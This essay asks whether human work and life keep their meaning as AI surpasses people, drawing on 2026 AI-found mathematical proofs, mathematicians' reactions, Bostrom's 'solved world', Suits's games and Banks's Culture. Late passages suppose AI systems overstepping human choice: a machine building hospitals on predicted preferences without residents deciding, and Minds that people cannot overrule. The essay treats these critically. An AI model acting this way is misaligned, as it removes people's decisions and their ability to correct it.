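Mathematics is a harder case than either game, because mathematicians produce results that other people use. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI declared that the top tier of its FrontierMath test of research-level problems was saturated, meaning that the best models solved nearly all of it and their scores no longer distinguished them. On 8 September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the work on the problem, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

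The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which the company posed about 4,000 problems. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

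Many of the results are still unconfirmed. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error, and it revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42% of the main results had versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A Lean check establishes that the conclusion follows, but people still have to judge whether the result is new or important.

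Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with an internal version of Claude. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, independent checkers had certified the proof of the original hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge chose the approach but has said that Claude often "outpaced" him. On 4 December the Clay Institute still hadn't decided whether its prize rules, which date from before AI, allowed an award, as Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

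One count suggests the change was abrupt. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's list of famous open problems and found that about three were solved a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI. In 2026 people claimed solutions to 13, all with AI, though three of those problems were not yet on the list. Claude helped her with the count.

### Why mathematicians took it harder

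Mathematicians reacted with far more distress than chess players have in recent years. The French mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, cried so hard on the night of the October release that he woke his daughter, according to Daily Maverick's *Has the kingdom of mathematics fallen?* (2026). Every major open problem he had mentioned in public had been solved overnight. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said.

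Duminil-Copin's account of what he lost is mostly about his research programme and hardly about his rank, so it supports the comparison route less than it first appears to. He already knew that AI outclassed him five weeks earlier, when he wrote in *Care for a little more AI?* (2026) that the best models were "far better than I am in many mathematical tasks" and admitted that he sometimes struggled to remember his own proofs. He was calm then, asking whether mathematicians should welcome a flood of machine proofs, and he still had problems to work on. By October he no longer did. The models had also improved in between, or at least shown more of what they could do, so comparing the two dates can't isolate the effect of losing those problems.

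Daily Maverick quotes several others who described their loss in similar terms. Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, said she grieved for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her favourite problem, not for the answer. Alain Valette felt that the questions guiding 46 years of work had been wiped away. Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, and his group had made about one breakthrough a year. He compared the release to a rich company dynamiting an archaeological dig and handing over the bones. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, said that an answer, like a spoiler, cannot be unheard.

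Tao's remark explains much of the difference between mathematics and chess. After an engine beats Carlsen, the next game still starts from the first move and nobody knows who will win it, but once a machine proves a theorem, nobody else can be the first to prove it. Chess has a milder version of this problem, because engines have worked out so many good openings that players spend months memorising them. Some tournaments now shuffle the pieces on the back row before each game so that players must think from the start. Mathematicians can similarly pose new problems, but finding a good one may take years, and a model may then solve it in an afternoon.

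So most of this grief belongs to the redundancy route. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that, after the September announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it".

Some of the loss does concern status. Aaronson also wrote that humans had been "dethroned". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Nicholas Williams said he felt that an era was ending in which the ability to solve problems marked someone out as a mathematician, and that this was sad for people who like solving them. People usually lose their status and stop being needed at the same time, and someone who has just lost both may not know which hurts more.

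Anger at OpenAI makes the reactions even harder to interpret. Henry Wilton wrote in the same collection that OpenAI could hardly have chosen a better method if it had meant to wreck the mathematical community. He argued that open problems give mathematicians structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress, and that their value comes from the community. He objected that the company had named no authors and submitted nothing to journals. Twenty-five Fields medallists also signed an open letter on the gap between the aims of AI companies and those of mathematicians, according to IDBOOX's *Maths et IA*. A slower release, with credit and advance warning, might have caused much less pain even if the model were just as capable.

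The collection is also a poor sample. Its hosts asked for gut feelings and published most of them within three days, and people who were indifferent had little reason to write in. Not everyone who wrote in was mourning. Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems. He concluded that mathematicians should radically expand their idea of what a mathematician does, because retreating to whatever still looks human would leave them with less and less.

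How mathematicians feel about AI also depends on how far along they are in their careers. Baker (2026), who is already established, calls AI a fantastic tool for him "at this stage in my career" in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, and has used it to prove new theorems. In September, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI start-up told students in a Berkeley classroom that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed, and Quanta Magazine reports that they responded with anger. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express, in *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" before young researchers had time to adapt. Students and young researchers fear for their jobs and training, and they would even if they didn't mind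 that a machine was cleverer.

### What mathematicians now say their work is for

Many mathematicians have replied that proving theorems was never the purpose of their work. Tao argued in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now harms mathematics, according to The Indian Express. David Manderscheid writes in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* that Tao thinks mathematicians should put more value on "digestion", which means absorbing a proof, simplifying it and placing it in context until people can use its ideas elsewhere.

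The Riemann proof shows why someone might want that. Almost everybody already believed the hypothesis, and Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof's 17 million lines may well contain such connections, but Pagel points out that no human has read those lines. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, was "super excited" by the news, though he would have been happier if a person had found the proof.

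Even before the big release, some mathematicians held that the purpose of mathematics is understanding, which is some evidence that they aren't just consoling themselves for losing to machines. William Thurston made this point three decades ago, and *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), published in April, opens with his remark that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, "not theorems, by themselves". In August, two months before the release, Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, called theorems and proofs the residue of the work and human understanding its product. A sceptic would have more reason to suspect the profession as a whole of changing its values after losing. Manderscheid, a mathematician for 45 years, concedes that over the past century his colleagues attached more prestige to the proof than to the understanding.

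De Toffoli and Duede give the most careful version of the reply. Chess and Go players can keep playing, they say, because a game is worth playing for the process as well as the result, and a person can achieve something even in defeat. They think mathematicians shouldn't need this consolation, since mathematics isn't a game that a machine can win. In their view, solving a problem requires a proof that human mathematicians can understand and use, so a certified answer that nobody can follow isn't a solution. Even a readable proof would leave work to do, because mathematicians also invent concepts, find the right questions, connect distant areas and teach.

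Part of that reply is unlikely to stay true for long. OpenAI has promised better-written papers, and a later model may explain its proofs better than any human lecturer. Models may also learn to invent concepts and choose good questions. A superintelligence would, by definition, be far better than the best humans at all of this. Anyone who answers the comparison route by listing what AI still does badly accepts its main assumption, that what matters is being better at something.

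The point about understanding still holds for a person's own understanding. A machine can understand why a theorem is true and explain it well, but it can't understand it for Chu. If she wants to see for herself why the percolation problem comes out as it does, she still has to do the thinking, just as nobody else can read the *Iliad* for the retired surveyor. Cédric Villani, the 2010 Fields medallist and a strong critic of AI, says in Vanguard's *AI challenges Mathematics by solving the unsolvable* (2026) that in mathematics "the conclusion is less important than the path to get there". Chu can still work through the problem, but she can no longer hope to solve it first, and grant committees have so far shown little interest in paying people to rediscover what a computer has already found.

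The Simons Foundation has announced a $15 million programme, which OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to fund, to run workshops on AI results and set standards for their use. Mathematicians who join it will be needed again to make sense of the results, at least until models can do that too.

### Experiments on motivation

Champions and Fields medallists are unusual, so experiments on ordinary workers are a useful check. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 participants in total. Participants did a short office task, such as drafting an email or a social-media post, either alone or with a chatbot. Everyone then did a different task alone.

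People who had used AI produced better work on the first task but not on the second. When they went back to working alone, their intrinsic motivation (interest in the task for its own sake) fell by about 11% on average, and their boredom rose by about 20%. They also felt more in control. This suggests that the second task was dull compared with the first, and gives little sign that the chatbot had made them feel inferior.

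In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI reported more excitement and enthusiasm than people working alone without it, by nearly half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The AI did part of the job that a colleague would have done, and people seem to have enjoyed working with it.

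A sense of ownership over one's work is closer to meaning than enthusiasm is. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues, compared 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT users felt the least ownership of their essays. The sample was small, and the result is unsurprising, since people also feel less like the author of a text when a human ghostwriter wrote part of it.

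All three experiments measured how people felt about a task over a few hours or, at most, a few months. None measured whether people found their lives less meaningful, and none had people lose to a machine at something they had spent years on. They are more useful for learning how to share work with AI than for judging whether superior AI makes human work pointless. Lee's and Duminil-Copin's experiences are better evidence on the second question, though they are only two people.

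### Where the comparison with superintelligence breaks down

Chess professionals can't beat the software on a phone, but they still have human rivals and spectators. Tournament rules ban computer help, and the prize money comes from sponsors who think people would rather watch humans play than machines. Players can also still move up by beating stronger human opponents. Most jobs have no such protection. An accountant's clients, for example, want the right figure and don't much care whether a person or a machine finds it.

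A chess player also has a life away from the board, and a chess engine can't cook, run for mayor or comfort her son. So we can't learn from twenty years of chess engines how people would cope with a machine that matched or beat them at everything.

People also still run society. They write the rules of chess, decide who gets tenure and argue about whether an AI-assisted proof deserves a prize. Wilton objected to the way OpenAI released its results, and a mathematician's objection might still change what the company does next. If machines made those decisions, mathematicians might lose their influence as well as problems to solve, and the history of chess and Go doesn't show how people would live with that.

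Even the reassuring predictions from mathematicians depend on the rest of the economy still needing their skills. Stéphane Mallat, who won the French national research centre's gold medal in 2025, compares mathematicians with the farm workers who lost their livelihoods to tractors, but thinks mathematicians are better placed. He says in Vanguard that people who know mathematics can turn to "an enormous number of things".

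## Bostrom's "solved world": human life when no task needs a human

Mallat's advice to mathematicians helps only if some other kind of work still needs people. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom instead supposes that people have built superintelligence safely and use it well, so that nothing practical depends on human effort any more. He asks what the point of a human life would then be.

In Bostrom's "solved world", technology is mature, meaning roughly as good as it can get, and society is well run. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking, in *The path to utopia* (2024), that his book sets aside the problems of controlling AI, governing its use and treating digital minds fairly so that he can ask what comes after them. A solved world does not satisfy every wish. For example, two billionaires who each want the world's longest yacht can't both have it. But the loser couldn't earn a longer one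 by working, because AI would do any job better and more cheaply.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. Shallow redundancy means there are no jobs, because machines do everything anyone would pay for. A few jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them, and in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025) he suggests priests, prostitutes and politicians. Chace, who reviewed the book, thinks conscious machines would take even these jobs. But they would take only those where the customer would accept any conscious being, human or not.

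Many people dread shallow redundancy. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Lederman describes having a fit of dread about once a week at the thought that everyone will lose their job. Bostrom thinks the problem is relatively superficial, and points out that we already approve of children and retired people living without jobs. He proposes a culture that teaches people to use leisure well, through hobbies, art, sport, conversation and spiritual life.

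Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, doubts that people can replace what they lose so easily, because the meaning they find in work is closely connected to the rest of their lives. A nurse may get her friendships, pride and weekly routine from the same job, and an evening class wouldn't replace all three. This is a good reason to expect a painful transition, but a weaker reason to think that people who grow up without jobs would miss them, since they would build their friendships and routines around something else.

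Deep redundancy also takes away the practical point of what people do in their free time. In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) mentions tiny robots that condition the body during sleep, and AI that edits new skills into the brain. An AI could also choose better presents than you would and take better care of your children. According to The Independent, Bostrom thinks parents who insisted on providing that care themselves might be "slightly harming" their child.

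Editing the brain would also weaken the mathematicians' best answer, which was that a machine can't understand a theorem for a person. In a solved world, a machine could alter Tasmin Chu's brain overnight so that she understood the theorem. She would then skip the years of thinking, which were what she grieved for. Bostrom told Bi that this would be extremely hard, because the machine would have to read billions or trillions of connections between brain cells, work out what they encode, and change them without altering her personality too much. Until a mature superintelligence can do that, she still has to study.

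### What a fitness pill takes from a runner

Smith, in a Times of Israel blog post about the book, gives the example of a pill that does more for the body than the gym. Suppose a woman runs three mornings a week, partly for her health and partly because she likes it. We could score the health benefit at 10, her enjoyment at 3, and the burden of sore knees and early alarms at 5. Her neighbour has the same health benefit and the same burden, but his enjoyment scores 7. Then a free pill gives everyone the same 10 points of health, whether they run or not.

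| | Gain from running, before the pill | Gain from running, with the pill | Total before | Total with the pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 10 + 3 − 5 = 8 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 8 | 10 (she stops) |
| Neighbour | 10 + 7 − 5 = 12 | 7 − 5 = 2 | 12 | 12 (he carries on) |

On these scores the pill harms nobody, since the woman gains 2 points and the neighbour's score stays the same. If they have lost something, it isn't in the table. The obvious candidate is the value of keeping yourself healthy by your own effort. The pill has made the woman worse off if that was worth more than 2 points to her, and it has made the neighbour worse off if that was worth anything to him.

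The redundancy route claims that this missing value is what gives a life meaning. Its argument goes like this:

1. A person's effort makes a difference to a result only if the result would have been worse, or would not have come about, without it.
2. In a solved world, every result would come about at least as well without her effort.
3. So her effort makes no difference to any result.
4. A life in which no effort makes a difference to any result has no meaning.
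5. So human lives in a solved world have no meaning.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth is doubtful. If a lifeguard pulls a drowning boy out of the sea, and a second lifeguard one stroke behind her would otherwise have saved him, then by the standard in the first step she made no difference. But she did save him, and his parents have good reason to thank her. So a person can cause a good result even if it would have happened without her.

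The runner can do the same by not taking the pill. Her running will then keep her healthy again. This restores what she valued if she cared about staying healthy through her own effort, but not if she valued running because it was the only way to stay healthy, since the pill is still available.

She is free to refuse the pill because only she would be worse off. A surgeon who wanted to keep curing patients herself couldn't refuse a better machine on the same grounds, because some of her patients would die. So a solved world mainly takes away the chance to be useful to other people, and it does so by giving those people what they need. A doctor who had spent her life fighting malaria might feel lost if the disease vanished, but nobody would keep malaria going for her sake. Anyone who wants to halt technology so that people stay useful has to explain why the sick and the poor should go on needing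 help.

With the pill, the runner still has her health and can still enjoy the hills and the company of other runners. But she has lost a reason to get up, and Bostrom takes that loss seriously. He compares our daily needs to an insect's outer skeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape. He wonders whether we would become "contented pleasure blobs" if we had no rent to pay or teeth to brush.

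A second pill could supply the pleasure of a run without the run, so the neighbour could get his 7 points in bed too. He would then need to run only for goods that partly consist in running, such as having got up the hill on his own legs.

### Bostrom's layers of reply

Bostrom builds his reply in layers, each for people the previous one doesn't satisfy. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, describes the layers as increasingly strict rules against cheating.

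People in a solved world could feel far more pleasure than anyone does now. Bostrom thinks we dismiss this too quickly because we picture an addict on a dirty mattress, and that pleasure might turn out to be the most important good of all. It would keep life from being bad to live. But many people want something worth feeling blissful about, and pleasure alone doesn't provide that.

**Quality of experience.** In the next layer, people could take pleasure in great art, in understanding deep truths or in admiring goodness, with minds that appreciate these things better than ours do. Hammerton explains that on Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value, and a redundant person produces nothing that would not have existed anyway. Bostrom replies that someone can also be directed towards the good by loving and appreciating it,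 and asks why that isn't enough. He offers a theory of meaning on which it can be, even though the person is only a spectator, but Hammerton objects that he doesn't defend this theory against its rivals.

**Autotelic activity.** People do an autotelic activity for its own sake, not for what it produces, like the neighbour's run once he has taken the pill. Alexander imagines an English gentleman who walks his dog, plays cricket and reads Jane Austen by the fire. The gentleman is useless and probably quite happy. This layer gives people something to do, but some will want difficulty and the possibility of failure, which walking a dog rarely offers.

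People can give themselves an **artificial purpose** by setting a goal that only counts as reached if they use certain means. A golfer, for example, wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club. Climbers already regard taking a helicopter to the top of Everest as cheating, so a machine that could put them there in a second would change little for them. Such goals bring back effort, skill and the possibility of failure. But nobody needs the ball to be in the hole, and Bostrom admits that such purposes are in some sense fake.

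Bostrom thinks other people could still give us purposes. Suppose Ann cares about Bill's wishes, and Bill wants her to do something herself. She can't satisfy him by sending a machine, so she has a real reason to do it. Bostrom admits that the bare example is "a bit hokey", but thinks subtler cases are common. For instance, a tradition may count as continued only if people, rather than robots, perform its rituals. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, gave the example of a wedding speech, which disappoints the couple if the speaker had an AI write it, however good it is.

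These cases show that the second step of the redundancy argument is false as it stands, because some results include the person who produces them. A machine might tell a small girl a better bedtime story than her father would, but that would be a different result for her, and the machine can't give her a story from her father. Bostrom told Bi that relationships are among the most likely places for purpose to survive, because part of a relationship is caring about one particular person.

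Bostrom also thinks people would notice values that urgent needs now hide from them, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. This is hard to assess because nobody can yet see most of these values, but people on holiday do sometimes begin to care about things they had no time for at work.

### Danaher and Suits on a life of games

Philosophers discussed artificial purposes before Bostrom did. Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, argues that a world without work could be good, because people would be free of the misery of jobs and have many chances to explore and create. In the Futures Podcast episode *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, he agreed with his interviewer that by obsolescence he means that humans become obsolete at work, not that they disappear from the planet. Automation outside work worries him more, because it can cut the link between what people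 do and what happens.

For a result to be someone's achievement, her effort and skill have to help produce it. Suppose a biologist discovers a new drug. At first she uses software to analyse her data, then to choose her experiments, and later to run them and write up the findings. The drug may get better at each stage, but less and less of it is her doing. By the end she only presses a button, so she no longer causes the discovery in any interesting sense, and it isn't her achievement. The lifeguard, by contrast, did cause the rescue, even though it would have happened anyway.

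The biologist can't honourably restore the link by switching off the software while patients are waiting for the drug, but a chess player can, because nobody suffers if she finds a worse move than a computer would. Games could therefore still offer achievement once machines do everything useful. Danaher also considers whether people could stay useful by merging with machines, much as in Chalmers's integration, but he prefers a life of games, broadly defined to include crafts and other pursuits with little at stake. Such a life would still leave room for skill, friendship and courage, but not for achievements like curing disease.

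Danaher takes the idea from Bernard Suits, in whose dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978) Aesop's idle grasshopper wins the argument with the ants. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Danaher describes Suits's imagined world, where machines read people's minds and grant every wish. Someone who wants a house only has to think of it. Nobody has to do one thing to get another, and the Grasshopper concludes that there would be nothing left to do but play games.

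That sounds like a life of cards and tennis, but Suits's definition of a game covers far more. He summed it up as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In full, a person plays a game when

- she tries to bring about some state of affairs that could be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole;
- she follows rules that forbid more efficient ways of doing it;
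- she accepts those rules just because they make the activity possible.

On this definition, a man in Utopia who builds his house by hand because he loves carpentry is playing a game. So is a woman who works on a scientific problem and refuses to look up the answer, a situation many mathematicians would now recognise.

*Suits' Utopia and Human Sports* (2019) rejects as obviously false the claim that people in Utopia would inevitably play games, but holds that the claim that they could is defensible. Danaher needs only the second claim, since people who would rather listen to music all day are no problem for him.

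### Purposes that feel made up

Suits himself raised the most worrying objection to a life of games. Near the end of the dialogue, the Grasshopper imagines the carpenter and the scientist learning that their work is only a game. They decide that such lives are hardly worth living, so they persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than the machines' houses and that solved problems need solving again. Eventually they get the machines outlawed. In a second vision, people who learn the truth vanish. The philosopher Deborah Vossen calls this a choice between delusion and oblivion, and Research Outreach describes her solution, which relies on the experience of being "in the zone". Complete absorption in a game would certainly help, but it provides only the subjective half of what Wolf asks for, because the game must also be worth playing.

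There are good reasons to think that many games are worth playing. When someone learns the violin or climbs a mountain, she exercises abilities that we admire, and we don't usually admire them less when we hear that nobody needed her to do it. The carpenter and the scientist are wrong to assume that only useful work is worth doing, because work is useful only if it leads to something worth doing or having for its own sake. People grow food so that they can live, and they want to live partly so that they can do things like play the violin.

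Alexander finds the purposes that come from other people "a little gimmicky". In his example, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which gives the climber a reason to do it. This does look like a trick, because the first person adopted the wish only to give the climber something to do. But a girl who wants her father to read to her would want it even if he had plenty of other things to do, so his reason to read is as real as it is today. A solved world could contain many wishes like hers, although technology could also threaten them. If a machine could edit her to prefer its own stories, it would remove her wish rather than satisfy it, and her father would have good reason to object.

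Religious purposes may be less secure, even though robots can't fast for a believer on Yom Kippur. Alexander on Astral Codex Ten asks what would happen if everyone became clever enough to work out which religion, if any, is true. If one particular faith turned out to be true, he thinks going to church might feel like filing a tax return. If the answer were atheism, most religious purposes would disappear.

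He has a similar worry about sport. Suppose a computer could predict from someone's genes and training plan exactly how much she could lift in two years. The contest would lose its suspense, and whoever had the right genes and never missed a session would win. This would hurt spectators and champions more than the neighbour on his hill, who already has a fair idea of how fast he'll reach the top. Alexander prefers Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where the machines would not rescue anyone, so a climber who fell would really die. But someone would have to decide whether a climber who had second thoughts could call for help, and machines designed to withhold help would raise other problems.

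People can also reject the demand for purpose. Bayesian Investor's 2024 review, *Deep Utopia*, notes that Bostrom only briefly mentions that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and considers this point stronger than his main arguments. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom writes for people with values much like his own and says little about honour or having countless descendants. If Hanson is right, we can't predict how people in a solved world would feel by asking how we would feel there. They might need purpose less than we do, or want things that reviewers haven't considered.

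### Boredom and the fear of being poor company

People have long worried that paradise would be boring. In his *Autobiography*, John Stuart Mill says that at twenty he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at once. He realised that he would not, and fell into a long depression. According to The Spectator's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?*, Bostrom cites another of Mill's worries from that time, that there might not be enough music. Mill recovered partly by reading Wordsworth, whose poems persuaded him that people could still take joy in nature and feeling after the great evils were gone.

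People in a solved world could cure boredom by altering their brains, but Bostrom distinguishes boredom, a feeling, from boringness, a feature of a life. Chace describes Bostrom's example, the character Peer in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer has rewired himself to delight in carving chair legs, and it still delights him after he has carved hundreds of thousands. His life is extremely boring even though he doesn't feel bored.

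Even so, a repetitive life need not be like Peer's. Bostrom says that your 162,330th cup of tea may be worth no less than one you drank a century before. Great discoveries are different, because each can surprise you only once. He suggested to Bi that people with very long lives might ration their mysteries, saving some like bottles of rare champagne. Mathematicians who wished that OpenAI had kept its answers to itself might agree, though rationing would work only if nobody else revealed the answers.

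Evidence about people without work is mixed. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* points to aristocrats, bohemians, monks, athletes and the retired as people who already live somewhat as everyone might in future. It also quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who thought nobody could look forward to an age of leisure "without a dread". He based this partly on how the rich behaved. In the early 1930s, the sociologists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time than before but borrowed only about half as many library books.

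Marienthal's people were poor and wanted jobs they couldn't get, so their apathy is weak evidence about rich people who expect no job. Retired people are a better comparison in that respect, but most of them can look back on useful lives, as the surveyor with her Greek can. Heirs who have never worked come closest, and some of them are miserable, though they live in a society that looks down on idleness. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, an essay from October 2026, takes the sensible middle position that neither leisure nor having to earn a living guarantees a meaningful life.

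People might feel a lonelier kind of ennui if machines also became better company than humans. One of Greenberg's friends would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but she no longer feels that way about all her friends, and he wonders whether he'll be next. If everyone had a wittier and more patient companion at home, a person might find that nobody needed her even to talk to. In the novella *Friendship Is Optimal*, a superintelligence creates a circle of friends to suit each person. These friends are real minds of roughly human ability, so people spend their days among equals rather than with the superintelligence itself.

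Bostrom's point about relationships addresses part of this fear. A woman who loves her brother doesn't want a better brother, just as she wouldn't swap him today for a more amusing man. But this applies only to relationships that already exist. She met most of her friends because she wanted company, and a child who always had perfect company from a machine might never look for a human friend. Bostrom suspects that older people's distaste for this may come from their upbringing, and the child might well be happy. Even so, if fewer people cared about one another, fewer purposes would depend on other people's wishes, so his last layer of reply works only if human friendship survives.

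### Dependence on the machines

A person who isn't needed can live well and still be in danger, because she depends on machines that don't depend on her. A reader commenting on Hanson's review at Overcoming Bias argued that in a settled ecosystem, creatures either contribute something or count as parasites, and asked what humans would contribute to Bostrom's utopia.

This remark is unconvincing as a claim about worth, since a baby contributes nothing to the household and isn't a parasite in any sense that makes its life matter less. It works much better as a warning about power. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fight, which gives rulers a reason to keep them reasonably content. People whom nobody needs lack that protection and would have to rely on good laws or on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines. Bostrom assumes that both exist, because he sets aside the problem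 of governing AI, so his optimism about life in a solved world is no reason to expect that life to be safe.

Dependence also gives people a practical reason to keep learning, even when machines can do the work. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, from July 2026, proposes five abilities that people would still need: setting goals, giving reasons, challenging a result, refusing or revising an arrangement, and taking part in decisions. The list has not been tested as a scale. A town that let an AI plan its hospitals, for instance, would need residents who could tell whether the plan served them and could get it changed.

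Machines would probably become better than people at spotting mistakes in plans, as a defender of deep redundancy could point out. But deciding what the hospitals are for is a different kind of task. A machine might predict perfectly that the residents would choose a maternity ward over a heart clinic, and build it to save them a long meeting. The residents would then get the ward they wanted without having chosen it. If the machine did this for fifty years, they might also forget how to object when it got something wrong.

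## The Culture and other designs for living alongside superintelligence

Whether people can live well beside machines that don't need them depends partly on how those machines work. A superintelligence might act only when someone gives it a task, govern everybody, or do little more than prevent certain disasters. If any of these arrangements would leave people with their emotions and a sense of purpose, superintelligence as such doesn't make human life worthless, and people should choose a good design rather than stop building superintelligence. This argument works only if there is a good design and some reason to think people could keep to it.

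### Life among the Minds

The best-known picture of humans living happily beside superintelligent machines is the Culture, the setting of a series of science-fiction novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) gives it about thirty trillion inhabitants. The humans among them usually live for 350 to 400 years, can switch off pain, and have glands in their heads that release pleasant drugs on command. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the starships and often the enormous artificial rings where most people live.

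Machines too simple to be conscious do the factory work, so the Culture exploits nobody, and any work humans still do is indistinguishable from a hobby. But Banks thinks people hate feeling useless as well as feeling exploited. One remedy is to let humans do as much supervising as they want, which is close to Bostrom's artificial purposes. Another is a branch of the Culture called Contact, which finds less fortunate civilisations and tries to improve them. Its good works let the people at home feel "vicariously useful".

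Officially, the Culture's citizens govern themselves. Anyone can propose a vote on anything, and everyone affected, whether human or machine, has one vote. A supervising machine usually carries out the decision, while humans take turns as liaison officers. Citizens have less say on a starship. Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests want a detour to watch a supernova. He puts the status of humans on board somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites".

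Critics disagree about how much the votes matter. Damnjanović (2023), in *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, finds the Culture's political structure somewhat unclear, while The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Minds simply as governing. The test is whether the Minds would carry out a decision they thought foolish. Banks offers some evidence that votes matter, since the ships and habitats that voted against a major war were free to stay out of it. Even so, people who can vote and leave but can't overrule the Minds have less power than citizens of an ordinary democracy.

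The Culture's humans clearly suffer from only one of the four kinds of worthlessness, being of little use to others. Their lives are pleasant, they have friends and children, and the Culture treats killing one of them as the worst crime. So if something is wrong with their lives, it has to do with meaning.

### No longer the main characters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, also wants people to live far longer and become far cleverer. In *Amputation of Destiny* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he still finds much wrong with the Culture. Its games are complicated but have no lasting consequences. People who want something ask a Mind how to get it, so they have little reason to become stronger, and they don't seem to grow any cleverer in four hundred years.

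Yudkowsky's main complaint is that the Minds have taken over as the main characters. He compares them with Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children join Aslan's war against the White Witch, but Aslan gathers the army and defeats her himself, so the children have little effect on the outcome. He thinks the plot would work better if there were no lion and the children had to lead the army.

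Yudkowsky's objection is different from Chalmers's worry about inferiority. Yudkowsky believes the universe is so large that it already contains vast numbers of minds greater than his, and they don't trouble him. He objects only to superintelligences on the same "playing field" as humans, where they would settle matters that people could otherwise have settled for themselves. He also wants humans to grow into Minds eventually, at a pace that makes growing up enjoyable.

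But almost nobody shapes history now. A dentist in Lyon has never decided whether her country goes to war, so she wouldn't lose that power by moving to the Culture. She would still be central to her marriage and her children's lives. However, she would no longer belong to a species that decides its own future, and she would lose the small influence that comes from joining a party or going on strike. That loss is real, but it is mostly a loss of shared power, and people who never cared about politics might not notice it.

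Contact doesn't give her much of that power back. *Consider Phlebas*, the first Culture novel, calls Contact's good works the "sole justification" for the population's easy life. Yudkowsky thinks this position is unstable, because rescuers eventually run out of victims and the Minds could do the rescuing better and faster anyway. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* similarly argues that the Minds could replace the novels' human agents with more effective artificial ones. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's post replied that a few humans in the Culture always make the right decision and that the Minds respect them for it, though that would be little comfort to the trillions of others.

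Yudkowsky says that a good life should need no outside justification, but also that "the humans need to be needed". The two claims are compatible. Human emotions evolved in small groups that relied on every member, so a life can be worth living without being useful and still feel empty. He accepts that designers could give newly created people different emotions, so that greater minds would not overshadow them. For people already alive, he would rather change their surroundings than their emotions.

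Another reader pointed out a problem with Yudkowsky's hope that humans will grow up together. Among six billion people, somebody would want to become a Mind immediately, and that person could then make everyone else's efforts superfluous, just as an artificial Mind would. To prevent this, Yudkowsky's plan would have to limit how fast people may become smarter, and so restrict a freedom that transhumanists usually defend.

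### Help that leaves people something to do

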